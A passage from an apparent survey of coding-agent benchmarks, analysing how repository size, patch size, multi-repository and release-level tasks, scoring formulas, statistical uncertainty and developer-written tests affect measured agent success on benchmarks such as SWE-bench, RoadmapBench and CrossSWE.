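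The completion score is more informative here because it measures the share of parts that agents get right, which the number of parts alone shouldn't change. That share falls from 69.3% to 28.1% across the tiers. Agents on the hard tasks either made more mistakes per part or ran out of time and left some parts undone. Yu and colleagues compare whole tiers, not matched tasks, so the mix of projects may also differ between tiers.

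### The experiment that would settle it

Comparing agents on the same task is a good way to control for difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção did this for the length of agents' runs. Across tasks, an agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones, but when different agents attempt the same task, the successful runs tend to be longer. The method doesn't work for patch size, because each task has only one oracle patch, and its size can't vary unless the task changes.

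A suitable experiment would start with a large historical change that divides into parts, each with its own tests. Researchers would give agents one part alone, then the same part with one other, then with three others, and so on, keeping the project, base commit, language and description of each part the same. They would run each version several times and measure how often the agent gets the original part right. If that rate falls as parts are added, the amount of work is itself making the task harder. Running the series once with a fixed time limit and once with a limit that grows with the number of parts would show how much of the decline is due to time.

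Two 2026 papers use similar designs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a study of long tasks for AI agents in several fields, lengthens a baseline task either by inserting steps that the agent can't skip or by joining several independent tasks into one. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* gave agents the same 33 tasks in cleaner and messier versions of the code. The pass rate differed by only 0.9 points overall but by as much as 6.5 points within a single project, so an experiment on size would probably need many more than 33 tasks to detect a modest effect.

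*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) comes closest to varying size alone. Agents had to restore a chosen number of functions that had been removed from the code of research projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. If the two functions were independent and equally hard, it should have succeeded about 13% of the time with two. GPT-4o mini fell from 27.1% to 2.1%, where the same calculation gives 7%. The drop is again somewhat steeper than the all-or-nothing rule predicts. With five functions missing, most models were close to zero. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would certainly score higher.

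In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and split large changes into smaller jobs. Their tasks are historical changes that span at least two repositories, such as a feature that developers added to a company's Go, Python and Ruby libraries. On 89 of these tasks, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol the same request in two ways, once with all the repositories together and once with a separate run for each repository that needed changes. A task counted as solved only if every repository passed.

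| | Tasks | All repositories together | One repository at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 29 | 34.5% | 44.8% |
| Features | 60 | 43.3% | 31.7% |
| All | 89 | 40.4% | 36.0% |

Splitting the work into separate runs didn't help overall, although it used about three times as many requests to the model. This suggests that the amount of work in one run wasn't the main obstacle. Of the 20 tasks whose results differed between the two settings, 12 favoured the single run and 8 favoured separate runs, and a difference at least that large would happen by chance about half the time. Wang and colleagues found that separate runs mainly helped where the agent had overlooked a repository, but the agent then couldn't see how a related repository had solved the same problem.

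None of these experiments varies the size of an ordinary historical change within one repository, but SWE-Nexus may already contain most of the data needed to do so. Yu and colleagues used some test files in as many as 24 tasks, with different amounts of other work, so they could compare how often agents pass the same test file in small and large tasks.

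## Does the size of the repository matter?

An agent working on the username fix has about 335,000 lines of code to search and only four to change. The size of the repository determines the read scale, which is how much code an agent might have to look through. The oracle patch gives a rough idea of the write scale, which is how much code the agent has to change.

The gap between repository size and patch size is especially large in the C and C++ build repairs of *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*. Its 1,510 repairs come from projects with a median of 1,339 files and about 308,000 lines, but the median repair changes three lines in one file.

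Two more benchmarks help fill in the range. Zhang and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live with RepoLaunch. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to find and fix bugs they haven't been told about.

| Benchmark | Repository size | Oracle patch |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ build repairs | Median 308,000 lines | Median 3 lines |
| SWE-sweep | Average 292,000 lines, from 6,000 to 1.9 million | Median 7 lines per bug |
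| SWE-bench-Live | Median 52,000 lines of Python, average 85,000 | Median 24 lines |
| SWE-bench | Average 438,000 lines, maximum 886,000 | Average 32.8 lines |
| RoadmapBench | About 20 KB to 10 MB | Median 3,714 lines |

Assuming 40 characters a line, RoadmapBench's projects range from about 500 to 250,000 lines, so its median patch is longer than its smallest project. SWE-Bench++ includes only projects with at least 10,000 lines.

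These figures depend on what people count. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) puts SWE-bench's average codebase at 321,000 lines, well below Jimenez and colleagues' figure in the table.

### How a large repository can make a task harder

An agent first has to find the code it should change, usually by searching for words from the request, opening the files that match, and following references from there. A search for a rare name works about equally well in any project, but a common word like "cache" matches more files as the project grows. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* describes agents that keep following imports through a codebase of 22,000 files until their time runs out. Sourcegraph says agents with only basic search tools begin to struggle at roughly 400,000 lines, though it sells code search and so has an interest in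 this conclusion. The average SWE-bench project is larger than that, and agents now resolve 95% of SWE-bench Verified, so 400,000 lines can't be a general limit.

The second difficulty is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. At ten tokens a line, the average SWE-bench project would be more than four million tokens long, so an agent has to choose what to read. In SWE-sweep, Claude Opus 5 read an average of 159 files per repository, out of an average of 1,026.

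Files that an agent reads early can also crowd out ones it needs later. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a coding agent at Alibaba. Nearby files used up the agent's context budget before it retrieved the application's entry point, and it failed to connect its new code to the application. The engineers then divided the same budget by stage, with business knowledge for planning, module information for design, and code details for writing code.

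Related pieces of code may also be far apart. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) found that agents did steadily worse as questions about code widened from a single file to the whole repository. Its projects include cachetools, which has only 1,200 lines, so agents can have this difficulty in small projects too, although related code can be further apart in a large one.

To check an edit in a compiled language, an agent has to rebuild the code, and large projects have complicated builds. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of build failures, uses C and C++ projects of 100,000 to 1 million lines for this reason. The agents in *Signal Reshaping* have a tool for incremental compilation, which rebuilds only the parts a change affects.

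The size of the test suite also matters. A SWE-bench-Live task has 2,953 pass-to-pass tests on average. If a project's full suite takes 30 minutes, running it four times would use up RoadmapBench's two-hour limit. In practice, an agent would run only some of the tests and might miss regressions elsewhere. In SWE-sweep, a bug counts as fixed only if the project's whole original test suite still passes, so one regression anywhere means that none of the agent's fixes in that repository count.

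### Why a small fix in a large project can still be easy

The title of Grosse's report contains the name `UsernameValidator`, so an agent can find the right file in Django with one search command. The search would be no harder if Django were ten times larger. A model may also know roughly where things are in a famous project from its training data.

SWE-sweep gives some idea of how much a good request is worth. For each of 100 repositories, Lieret and colleagues looked for the commit at which the most known bugs existed at the same time. They then asked agents to fix whatever bugs they could find. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the 4,068 bugs. On 20 of the repositories, the researchers also tried giving the agents more information:

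| What the agent gets | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line numbers to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and line numbers | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and line numbers, one run per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Sol did far better with a description of the problem than with the exact location. Once it had the issue texts, the line numbers added less than three percentage points, so locating the bugs was only a small part of the difficulty. Luna's rate nearly doubled when it worked on one bug at a time. The repositories were the same in both settings, so the amount of work in one run was a bigger problem for Luna than the size of the codebase.

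*Scrouting* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its system, a small model looks for relevant files before the main agent starts. Across 266 tasks, the small model found 57.5% of the files in the oracle patch on tasks that the system solved and 55.2% on tasks that it didn't. But the main agent can also search for files, so a poor initial search may not hurt it much.

### Studies that compare success with repository size

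The direct evidence is thin, and it conflicts.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues plotted the resolved rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands for each project in SWE-bench-Live. The rate was often above 20% for projects with fewer than 100 files and 20,000 lines, and rarely above 5% for those with more than 500 files. Zhang and colleagues call size an informative but imperfect proxy for difficulty. About a third of the 93 projects supply only one or two tasks, so many of the points on the plot depend largely on chance. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) also found that success generally fell as projects grew, with fluctuations.

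Another result from SWE-bench-Live complicates this. Eight of its projects were already in the original SWE-bench. They are larger than the others, but the best agent did better on them:

| | Tasks | Average lines | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects from SWE-bench | 216 | 223,000 | 22.96% |
| Other projects | 1,103 | 68,000 | 18.89% |

Four of the eight (matplotlib, pylint, Sphinx and SymPy) have more than 500 files, and they supply 183 of the 216 tasks. If the agent had solved only 5% of those and all 33 of the remaining tasks, its total would be about 42, but it solved about 50. At least one of these large projects must therefore be an exception to the general trend. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to the SWE-bench projects.

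SWE-sweep's more recent figures show a steep decline with repository size. Sol fixed 13.4% of the bugs in repositories under 100,000 lines, 3.3% in those between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.2% in larger ones. Luna's rates were 8.2%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Size should matter most in this setting, because the agent is given no request and has to search the whole repository.

However, the number of bugs could explain part of the decline. Larger projects may well contain more known bugs, and Sol fixed 14.9% of bugs in repositories with fewer than 25 bugs but 2.2% in those with 75 or more. An agent that finds three bugs per run scores 15% in a repository with 20 bugs and 3% in one with 100. Sol used an average of 233 of its 1,000 allowed steps, so it usually stopped long before the limit. Lieret and colleagues don't separate the effect of repository size from that of bug count.

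Results differ on a test that requires only reading. In *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) gave agents a project and a known security flaw in one of its libraries, and asked whether the flaw affects the project. They sorted the 75 cases by repository size, from about 44,000 lines to 1.9 million, and calculated F1 scores for groups of 25 neighbouring cases. In the largest projects, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5%, both above their overall averages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.2% in the smallest projects to 71.0% in the largest. All the models were less reliable at explaining why a project was safe, especially in large repositories. With only 25 cases in a group, a few answers could shift these scores by several points, but there is no sign that the two strongest models were worse at judging whether a flaw affects a large project.

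*RepoMod-Bench* (2026) has the sharpest drop, but its agents translate whole projects into another language, so the amount of code they have to write grows with the repository. Three of the four agents got perfect scores on the smallest projects, but the average pass rate above 50,000 lines was 15.3%, and all four scored zero on a program of 162,000 lines.

*LoLBench* (2026) has the same problem. Kimi K3 in Claude Code resolved 4.0% of its 100 tasks, which come from 29 large software systems. But the requests average about 5,000 words and require large implementations, so the low score may have little to do with the size of the systems.

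Comparing benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of repository size either. *Automated Benchmark Generation* introduces SWEE-Bench, whose projects average 14,800 lines, less than a twentieth of the paper's figure for SWE-bench. But SWEE-Bench's reference fixes are more complex and edit 2.05 files on average, compared with 1.52 for SWE-bench. An agent that did better on SWE-bench might be benefiting from simpler fixes, better-known projects, or both.

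Repository size therefore seems to matter a lot when an agent has to find its own work, and much less when a strong model has a clear request. None of these studies kept the task the same and changed only the amount of surrounding code, so this is partly a guess.

### Mature company codebases

Most of the projects above are public, but Liu and colleagues built PACE-Bench from 43 tasks in Alibaba's own repositories. The median reference change is 1,465 lines in 15 files, so the agent has to write a lot of code and fit it into a large existing system. It works from a product requirements document, which describes what a feature should do and under what rules.

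The grader doesn't run any tests, because rebuilding the company's services and data for each task would cost too much. The researchers instead divided the 43 documents into 750 requirements and had experts check them. Grading then takes three steps. A program first rejects requirements that the code provably violates. A second program collects the relevant code and traces how it connects to the rest of the application. Finally, a language model decides whether each requirement is covered, partly covered or missing, and cites the code it relied on. The score for a task is

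$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of requirement $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if it is covered, 0.5 if partly covered and 0 if missing. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, an agent that covers the first, half-covers the second and misses the third scores 62.5. A delivery is complete if it scores at least 95 and misses nothing.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 78.1, but fully completed only six of the 43 tasks (14.0%). Across eight models, 72% of the lost credit came from unfinished code or code that the agent hadn't connected to the application.

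The company's own accepted patches averaged 98.35, and experts confirmed that the lost points reflected real omissions. An empty patch scored zero, and one with the right names but empty functions scored 4.03. The grader agreed with human annotators on 95.2% of 750 verdicts, but the annotators saw its verdicts and evidence while reviewing, which may have raised the agreement.

The number of changed lines, changed files and requirements, and the length of the document, all had correlations with the score between −0.09 and 0.09. With 43 tasks, the margin of error is wide (for changed lines, from −0.40 to 0.27), and none of these four factors is repository size. Models did worse when they had to infer more of the requirements, averaging 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the requirements were implicit and 56.8 where more than half were.

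Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen3.7-Max extra documentation about the repository on 28 tasks. Its score changed by −1.5 to +0.7 points, depending on the kind of documentation, so information about a large codebase isn't enough by itself to raise the score much.

### Changes across several repositories

Some changes span more than one repository. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 171 tasks in which developers changed two or more repositories for a single purpose, and all but six involve exactly two. In one task, the login service oauth2-proxy merged several cookies into one header, so users of Higress, a gateway that works with it, couldn't log in. To fix this, developers changed oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to send each one separately.

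The researchers check that each task really needs all its repositories. Write $A_0$ and $B_0$ for two repositories before the change, and $A_1$ and $B_1$ for the same repositories with the developers' patches. They run the fail-to-pass tests on every combination:

| Combination | Required result |
|---|---|
| $A_0, B_0$ | Fail |
| $A_1, B_0$ | Fail |
| $A_0, B_1$ | Fail |
| $A_1, B_1$ | Pass |

With $N$ repositories there are $2^N$ combinations, so the one task with five repositories needs 32. The check shows that the developers' patches depend on each other, but it can't rule out a different solution that changes only one repository.

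The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, resolved 58.48% of the tasks. To measure how much coordination adds to the difficulty, Chen and colleagues split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 smaller ones, each requiring changes to only one repository, with both still available. GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 64.55% of these, and the researchers conclude that changing both repositories together is harder.

The gap is small, however, given that a joint task involves twice the work. If success on the two halves were independent, an agent that gets each right 64.55% of the time would get both right only 42% of the time. If it always succeeded or failed on both together, the rate would stay at 64.55%, and the actual rate is much closer to this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows the same pattern, solving 61.81% of single sides and 52.63% of joint tasks, compared with the 38% expected under independence. Most of the difficulty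 therefore seems to come from the task as a whole, although inconsistency between repositories was still the most common cause of failure.

CrossSWE gives the agent only the repositories that need changes. WideSWE, the other benchmark of this kind, also includes up to 20 related repositories, with a median of three, and the agent has to work out which ones to change. The best agent on WideSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, resolved 42.5% of 120 tasks. In 38% of its failures, it had overlooked a necessary change in some repository or wrongly decided that the repository needed none. Wang and colleagues found that in most of the other failures, it had edited every necessary repository but still got something wrong.

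## What changes when the task is a whole release?

CrossSWE and WideSWE make tasks larger by spreading one change over several repositories. Other benchmark builders use a single repository and ask the agent to implement everything the project added between two releases. A release is a numbered version that maintainers publish, such as Optuna 4.0, usually with notes on what is new. It can contain dozens of pull requests.

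Benchmarks are moving to whole releases partly because single pull requests no longer separate the best models. On September 1, 2026, the top three entries on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%.

### Release notes as the request

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) builds release-sized tasks from existing ones in SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, whose environments already work. It uses only tasks whose base commit is exactly a published release. The request is the notes for the next release, plus the text of any issue or pull request that the notes link to. A few hundred candidates remained after the usual test runs with and without the oracle patch. The researchers then checked by hand that the notes, patch and tests matched, and kept 48 tasks from seven Python projects.

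The average oracle patch changes 610 lines in 21 files, and the average request is 2,390 words long. GPT-5.2 resolved 22.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

The best score is less certain. Le and colleagues give it as 25%, for GPT-5.4, but their results table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6% and GLM-5 at 37.5% in the SWE-agent scaffold. In OpenHands the same two models scored 4.2% and 8.3%. They also report that about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and scaffold, so no single combination can have solved more than about 36%, which is below both SWE-agent scores. The researchers may have added the GLM runs later, or those runs may contain an error. The 25% figure is consistent with the rest of the paper.

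A release isn't always a large task. The tasks nobody solved average 14.8 linked pull requests, while the easiest three or so average 1.7, which makes them barely bigger than a SWE-bench task.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) criticises these requests for being full of terminal output, code snippets and references to images. It has 155 upgrades in 12 chains, and the agent starts each upgrade from its own code for the one before. For one chain, 12 upgrades of the testing tool pytest, the researchers compared five ways of writing the request. They measured the share of each upgrade's new tests that the agent made pass (the resolving rate), and precision, which is

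$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{new tests that now pass}}{\text{new tests that now pass} + \text{old tests that the agent broke}}$$

| Request | Opus 4.7 resolving | Opus 4.7 precision | GPT-5.5 resolving | GPT-5.5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes with linked issues and pull requests | 44.5% | 8.9% | 47.4% | 9.9% |
| A problem statement for each change | 62.6% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 9.5% |
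| The same, with general expectations and constraints | 66.1% | 88.1% | 53.4% | 92.1% |
| The same, with exact names and behaviour | 66.7% | 89.2% | 68.1% | 93.3% |
| The same, with acceptance criteria | 73.9% | 93.5% | 67.8% | 89.7% |

At a precision of 8.9%, the agent broke about ten old tests for each new one it made pass. These thousands of failures could come from a few mistakes, because pytest runs its own tests and one bad edit can make most of them fail. The experiment covers only one project, but it suggests that a low score on raw release notes is partly due to the notes themselves.

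### How RoadmapBench builds a task

RoadmapBench replaces the release notes with a written list of things to build. Its 115 upgrades come from 17 projects in Python, TypeScript, C++, Go and Rust. Xu and colleagues built the tasks in four stages.

To qualify, a project needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars, five releases, and release notes that explained changes in ordinary language. Automatic lists of merged pull requests didn't count. Reviewers then picked pairs of consecutive versions with at least 500 changed lines and at least one visible change that a test could check.

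In the second stage, they set the repository to the older version, removed the later history, and compared the code changes with the notes. From this they wrote the roadmap, which has 3 to 12 targets (median 5) and describes what the software should do but not how. They adapted the project's own tests to give each target its own set. They also extracted the oracle patch from the historical diff and adjusted it until it passed. Every version pair differs by at least 500 lines, but some oracle patches have fewer than 300, so this step must sometimes have removed a lot of the diff.

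In the third stage, reviewers read each roadmap as if they had never seen the project, with help from Claude Opus 4.7. They checked that it covered every behaviour the tests require and didn't give away the solution.

Finally, agents at three levels of strength attempted each task, and reviewers decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. On 40 runs that two people judged separately, their agreement was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This stage found many problems that the paper review had missed, and 45 of the 115 tasks needed repairs, over 3.1 rounds on average.

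| Model (in the Terminus 2 scaffold) | Resolved before repairs | Resolved after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.1% | 30.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.4% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.1% | 7.1% |

Repairing the faulty tasks widened the gap between the two stronger models from under 2 points to 10, so the faults had hidden most of the difference. A weak model would fail most of these tasks even without the faults, so repairing them does little for its score. Some of Opus's gain may be luck, since the repaired tasks gave it another attempt at work that agents had failed.

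Xu and colleagues accepted a task into RoadmapBench only when agents of different strengths got distinguishable scores on it. This removes uninformative tasks, but it also means that the gaps between models on the benchmark are partly a result of the selection.

### One upgrade: Optuna 3.6 to 4.0

Optuna is a Python library that searches for good settings for a machine-learning model. It tries one combination after another and calls each attempt a trial. Its developers took 164 days to get from version 3.6 to 4.0, and the oracle patch for this task changes 7,794 lines in 164 files. The roadmap has five targets:

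| Target | What the agent has to build |
|---|---|
| Artifact store | Functions to download the files saved with a trial and list their details, and a tidier upload function |
| Journal storage | A public location and new names for a storage system, with the old names still working |
| Constrained optimisation | A "best trial" that respects the user's limits |
| Terminators | Two components that help decide when to stop searching |
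| Grid sampler | A check for whether the search has tried every combination |

The third target is to make Optuna take the user's constraints into account when it reports the best trial. Suppose a user wants the lowest error from a model that fits in a certain amount of memory. Trial A has an error of 0.10 but uses too much memory, and trial B has an error of 0.12 and fits. Optuna 3.6 would report A, and the agent has to make it report B. If no trial fits, the program must raise a particular exception.

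The roadmap specifies names, argument orders and default values. One new component takes four arguments, three with default values, including a threshold ratio of 0.01 that an agent could hardly guess. The roadmap also names a private helper file and a function inside it, although the reviewers' checklist counts internal names as leaks. It doesn't name the project, but its import paths begin with `optuna`.

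These five targets probably need far fewer than 7,794 lines. A release contains many changes that users never notice, and a file moved to a new folder can count as both deleted and added. The benchmark's median of 3,714 changed lines is therefore a better measure of release size than of how much an agent has to write.

### Two scores for one attempt

Each target passes or fails as a unit, and the builders give it a weight for how complex it is. Let task $t$ have $K_t$ targets, with weight $w_{t,k}$ for target $k$, and let $r_{t,k}$ be 1 if the target passes and 0 if not. The reward for the task is

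$$s_t = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K_t} w_{t,k}\, r_{t,k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K_t} w_{t,k}}$$

Over $N$ tasks, the resolved rate counts only perfect rewards, while the completion score averages all of them:

$$RR = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_t = 1}{N} \qquad CS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t$$

The project's README, also by Xu and colleagues, shows a sample result in which an agent passes four of five targets and scores 0.714. Weights of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 would produce this score if the agent failed one of the heavier targets ($5/7 = 0.714$). The task adds 0.714 to the sum used to calculate the completion score and nothing to the resolved rate.

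As with the SWE-Nexus tiers, the resolved rate falls as parts are added, even if no part gets harder. Suppose an agent passes each target 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Targets in the task | Resolved rate | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.80 |

To resolve 80% of five-target tasks, the agent would have to pass each target about 96% of the time.

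SWE-EVO gives partial credit through its Fix Rate, the share of a task's fail-to-pass tests that the agent makes pass, but a task scores zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. Counting tests gives more weight to the features that developers tested most. If one feature in a release has 90 tests and another has 10, an agent that builds only the first gets 0.9 under SWE-EVO's rule, but 0.5 if each feature is an equally weighted target. SWE-EVO penalises broken features more strictly than RoadmapBench, whose formula has no penalty for breaking an old feature unless a target's tests cover it.

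### What the models managed

Xu and colleagues ran thirteen models in OpenHands in the spring of 2026, once per task. These are six of them, with the most common kind of failure for each:

| Model | Resolved | Completion score | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 0.692 | Wrong behaviour (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 0.627 | Wrong behaviour (58%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 0.497 | Missing code (36%) |
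| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9% | 0.439 | Code that won't build or load (38%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 0.486 | Wrong behaviour (51%) |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 5.2% | 0.177 | Code that won't build or load (41%) |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same completion score, but GPT-5.4 resolved 34 tasks and DeepSeek resolved 21. GPT-5.4 more often failed by leaving out whole features, and Xu and colleagues describe runs in which it explored the project at length without starting to code. It seems to have finished some tasks and barely started others, while DeepSeek partly completed more tasks.

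The targets in a task aren't independent. Opus 4.7 passed 70% of all targets. If it had an independent 70% chance of passing each one, it would resolve about 34% of three-target tasks, the shortest in the benchmark, and 17% of five-target tasks. It resolved 39.1% of all tasks, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

Failures bunch too, and some for a mechanical reason. In an upgrade of Falcon, a Python web framework, GPT-5.4 wrote one import line that asked for part of the package before Python had finished loading it. The test program couldn't load the package, and all five targets scored zero, whatever the rest of the code was like. Knock-on failures like this make up 15.8% of the 3,603 failed targets that the researchers sorted, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing the sorting. (It agreed with experts on the broad category in 88% of 50 sampled cases.)

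*SWE-Chain* gives the agent one chance to repair errors that stop the code from running. With this repair step, the average resolving rate rose from 39.7% to 44.8%, and precision from 54.0% to 65.4%. Partial credit alone can't make up for such errors, because it only helps if the other parts can run.

Across all thirteen models, wrong behaviour accounts for 39% of failed targets, code that won't build or load for 28%, and missing code for 23%. Another 6% have the wrong name, arguments or location, and in the last 4% the agent gave up or ran out of budget. A wrong-behaviour failure can come from a very small mistake. In a formula that measures how unevenly a row of $n$ numbers is distributed, Kimi K2.5 divided by $n-1$ where it should have multiplied by $n/(n-1)$. The target scored zero although six of its seven tests passed.

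### Newer models on features that grow

RoadmapBench's results stop at models from the spring of 2026. For newer models, the closest comparison is *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests features instead of releases. Its 73 tasks, in four languages, are based on how developers extended a single feature over 2 to 10 stages. The median change for a whole feature is 1,453 lines. The agent gets one stage at a time, builds on its own earlier code, and isn't told whether the previous stage passed.

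Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and completing 49.3% of whole features. The ten agents together passed 62.7% and completed 28.5%. The average task has 3.6 stages. If Opus passed every stage at its first-stage rate, it would complete about 52% of tasks of that length ($0.836^{3.6}$), so length alone could account for most of its drop. This is only a rough check, because the number of stages varies and later stages may be harder than the first.

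Here an early mistake also harms later stages. Agents passed a stage's new tests 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, and 22.6% when it had failed. Part of this gap exists because hard tasks are hard throughout. But Wang and colleagues found an inherited defect in 72.9% of the later stages that failed, and in about 95% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. RoadmapBench agents see the whole roadmap at once and can complete the targets in any order, so they have more chances to catch such mistakes, and fewer targets depend on them.

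### What the larger tasks cost

A roadmap is fairer than raw release notes, but nobody on the Optuna project wrote it. The developers had to decide which features to include, what to call them and what the defaults should be, and the roadmap makes those decisions for the agent. The tests and the oracle patch are also edited versions of the originals. The starting code and the behaviour that the developers eventually chose are the main things left from the history. Scores then depend on how the builders write the request, as in the pytest experiment. The effect isn't always large, though. Le and colleagues also ran SWE-EVO with only the release notes, leaving out the linked issues and pull requests, and scores fell only modestly.

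There is little evidence that the two-hour limit decided many results, although it is short next to Optuna's 164 days. Only 0.5% of the failed targets came from agents that visibly ran out of time, steps or memory. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.6 spent 249 steps rearranging folders in a TypeScript project and ended by repeating the same file count, so a longer limit might not have helped. The 0.5% would not include agents that stopped early with parts missing. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* allows up to 20 hours per task and runs each model five times, but it has only 34 tasks.

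Small numbers of tasks are a more serious problem. If we treat the 115 tasks as independent draws, the 95% margin of error on Opus 4.7's resolved rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.391 \times 0.609}{115}} \approx 0.089$$

so 39.1% means somewhere between 30% and 48%. The tasks aren't really independent, since they come from 17 projects and an agent that copes well with one Optuna upgrade will probably cope with the next. The usual correction multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of tasks per project and $\rho$ is how strongly results within a project go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always the same. With 6.8 tasks per project and a $\rho$ of 0.2, which is a guess, the margin grows to about 13 points. For SWE-EVO, Le and colleagues give a range of 14.9% to 38.8% around a score of 25%, and a single task moves the score by 2.1 points.

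Two models are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because only the tasks that one resolved and the other didn't affect the comparison. Opus 4.7 resolved 45 tasks and Opus 4.6 resolved 37. If, for example, Opus 4.7 alone resolved 16 tasks and Opus 4.6 alone resolved 8, even this gap could be luck, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

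More runs would reduce the effect of random variation within each task, and more tasks would reduce the effect of which ones the builders picked, but both cost money. In *SWE-Chain*, running Opus 4.7 cost about $150 per chain, or roughly $1,800 for one pass through all 12 chains.

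## Do the developers' tests grade other solutions fairly?

SWE-bench and most benchmarks derived from it use the developers' tests almost unchanged, although the developers wrote them for a different purpose. RoadmapBench repaired many of its tasks after observing agents attempt them.

A developer who adds a test to a pull request only needs it to show that their own fix works, and to fail if the bug comes back. The test can therefore call a helper function that the fix introduced, or compare the output with the exact wording of a new error message. A maintainer also reads the code before merging it. A benchmark uses the same test to judge solutions that the developer never considered, without anyone reading the code.

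The grader can then make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection marks a correct solution as wrong, and a false acceptance marks a wrong solution as correct. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, $r$ the share of its correct solutions that the tests reject, and $a$ the share of its wrong solutions that they accept. Its measured resolved rate is

$$m = s(1-r) + (1-s)\,a$$

Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct solutions ($r$) and accept 10% of incorrect ones ($a$). An agent that really solves 80% of the tasks then scores 66%, and one that solves 60% scores 52%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. If both agents have the same error rates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-r-a$. But the rates may differ, because an agent whose code resembles the developers' will have fewer correct solutions rejected than an equally good agent that writes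 code differently.

The Django username fix is easy to grade fairly. Its tests call a username check that already existed and give it names to accept or reject, so any working pattern passes.

### Two tasks that reject correct fixes

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes specifying what kind of value a variable holds. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted to see `a : String`. The request became task 4551 in SWE-bench Verified.

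The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. The request doesn't mention that name. If an agent puts the same logic into an existing function, or calls its new function something else, Python stops at the import line and none of the tests in that file run. OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail this way. SWE-bench's filter for import errors should have discarded the task but didn't.

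SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function `nthroot_mod` that is meant to find every $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. A user reported that it misses the answer $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$, for example when $a = 17 \times 17$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and according to its notes the function now also handles composite values of $p$. The tests cover all three issues, but task 18199 gives the agent only the report about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

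OpenAI calls tests like pylint's narrow because they accept only one way of writing the fix. It calls tests like SymPy's wide because they check behaviour that nobody requested.

Some cases are less clear-cut. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a Django task about a date form field that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The tests require the repaired field to return exactly the text "0-0-0". An agent could reasonably stop the crash by returning the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but this would fail the test.

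### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

Three groups have estimated how many of the 500 tasks in Verified are faulty, and their answers run from 5% to 23%.

The lowest estimate is Brand and Denain's 5% to 10%. They found that 35% of the tasks in their sample were invalid. Applying that share to all the tasks that none of the top five agents had solved gives about 6% of the benchmark. Assuming the same share among tasks that only one or two of the five had solved raises the total to 10%. They counted every task that three or more agents solved as valid.

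For OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team rechecked every problem that any of them raised. The 59.4% that they judged faulty, or 82 tasks, break down like this:

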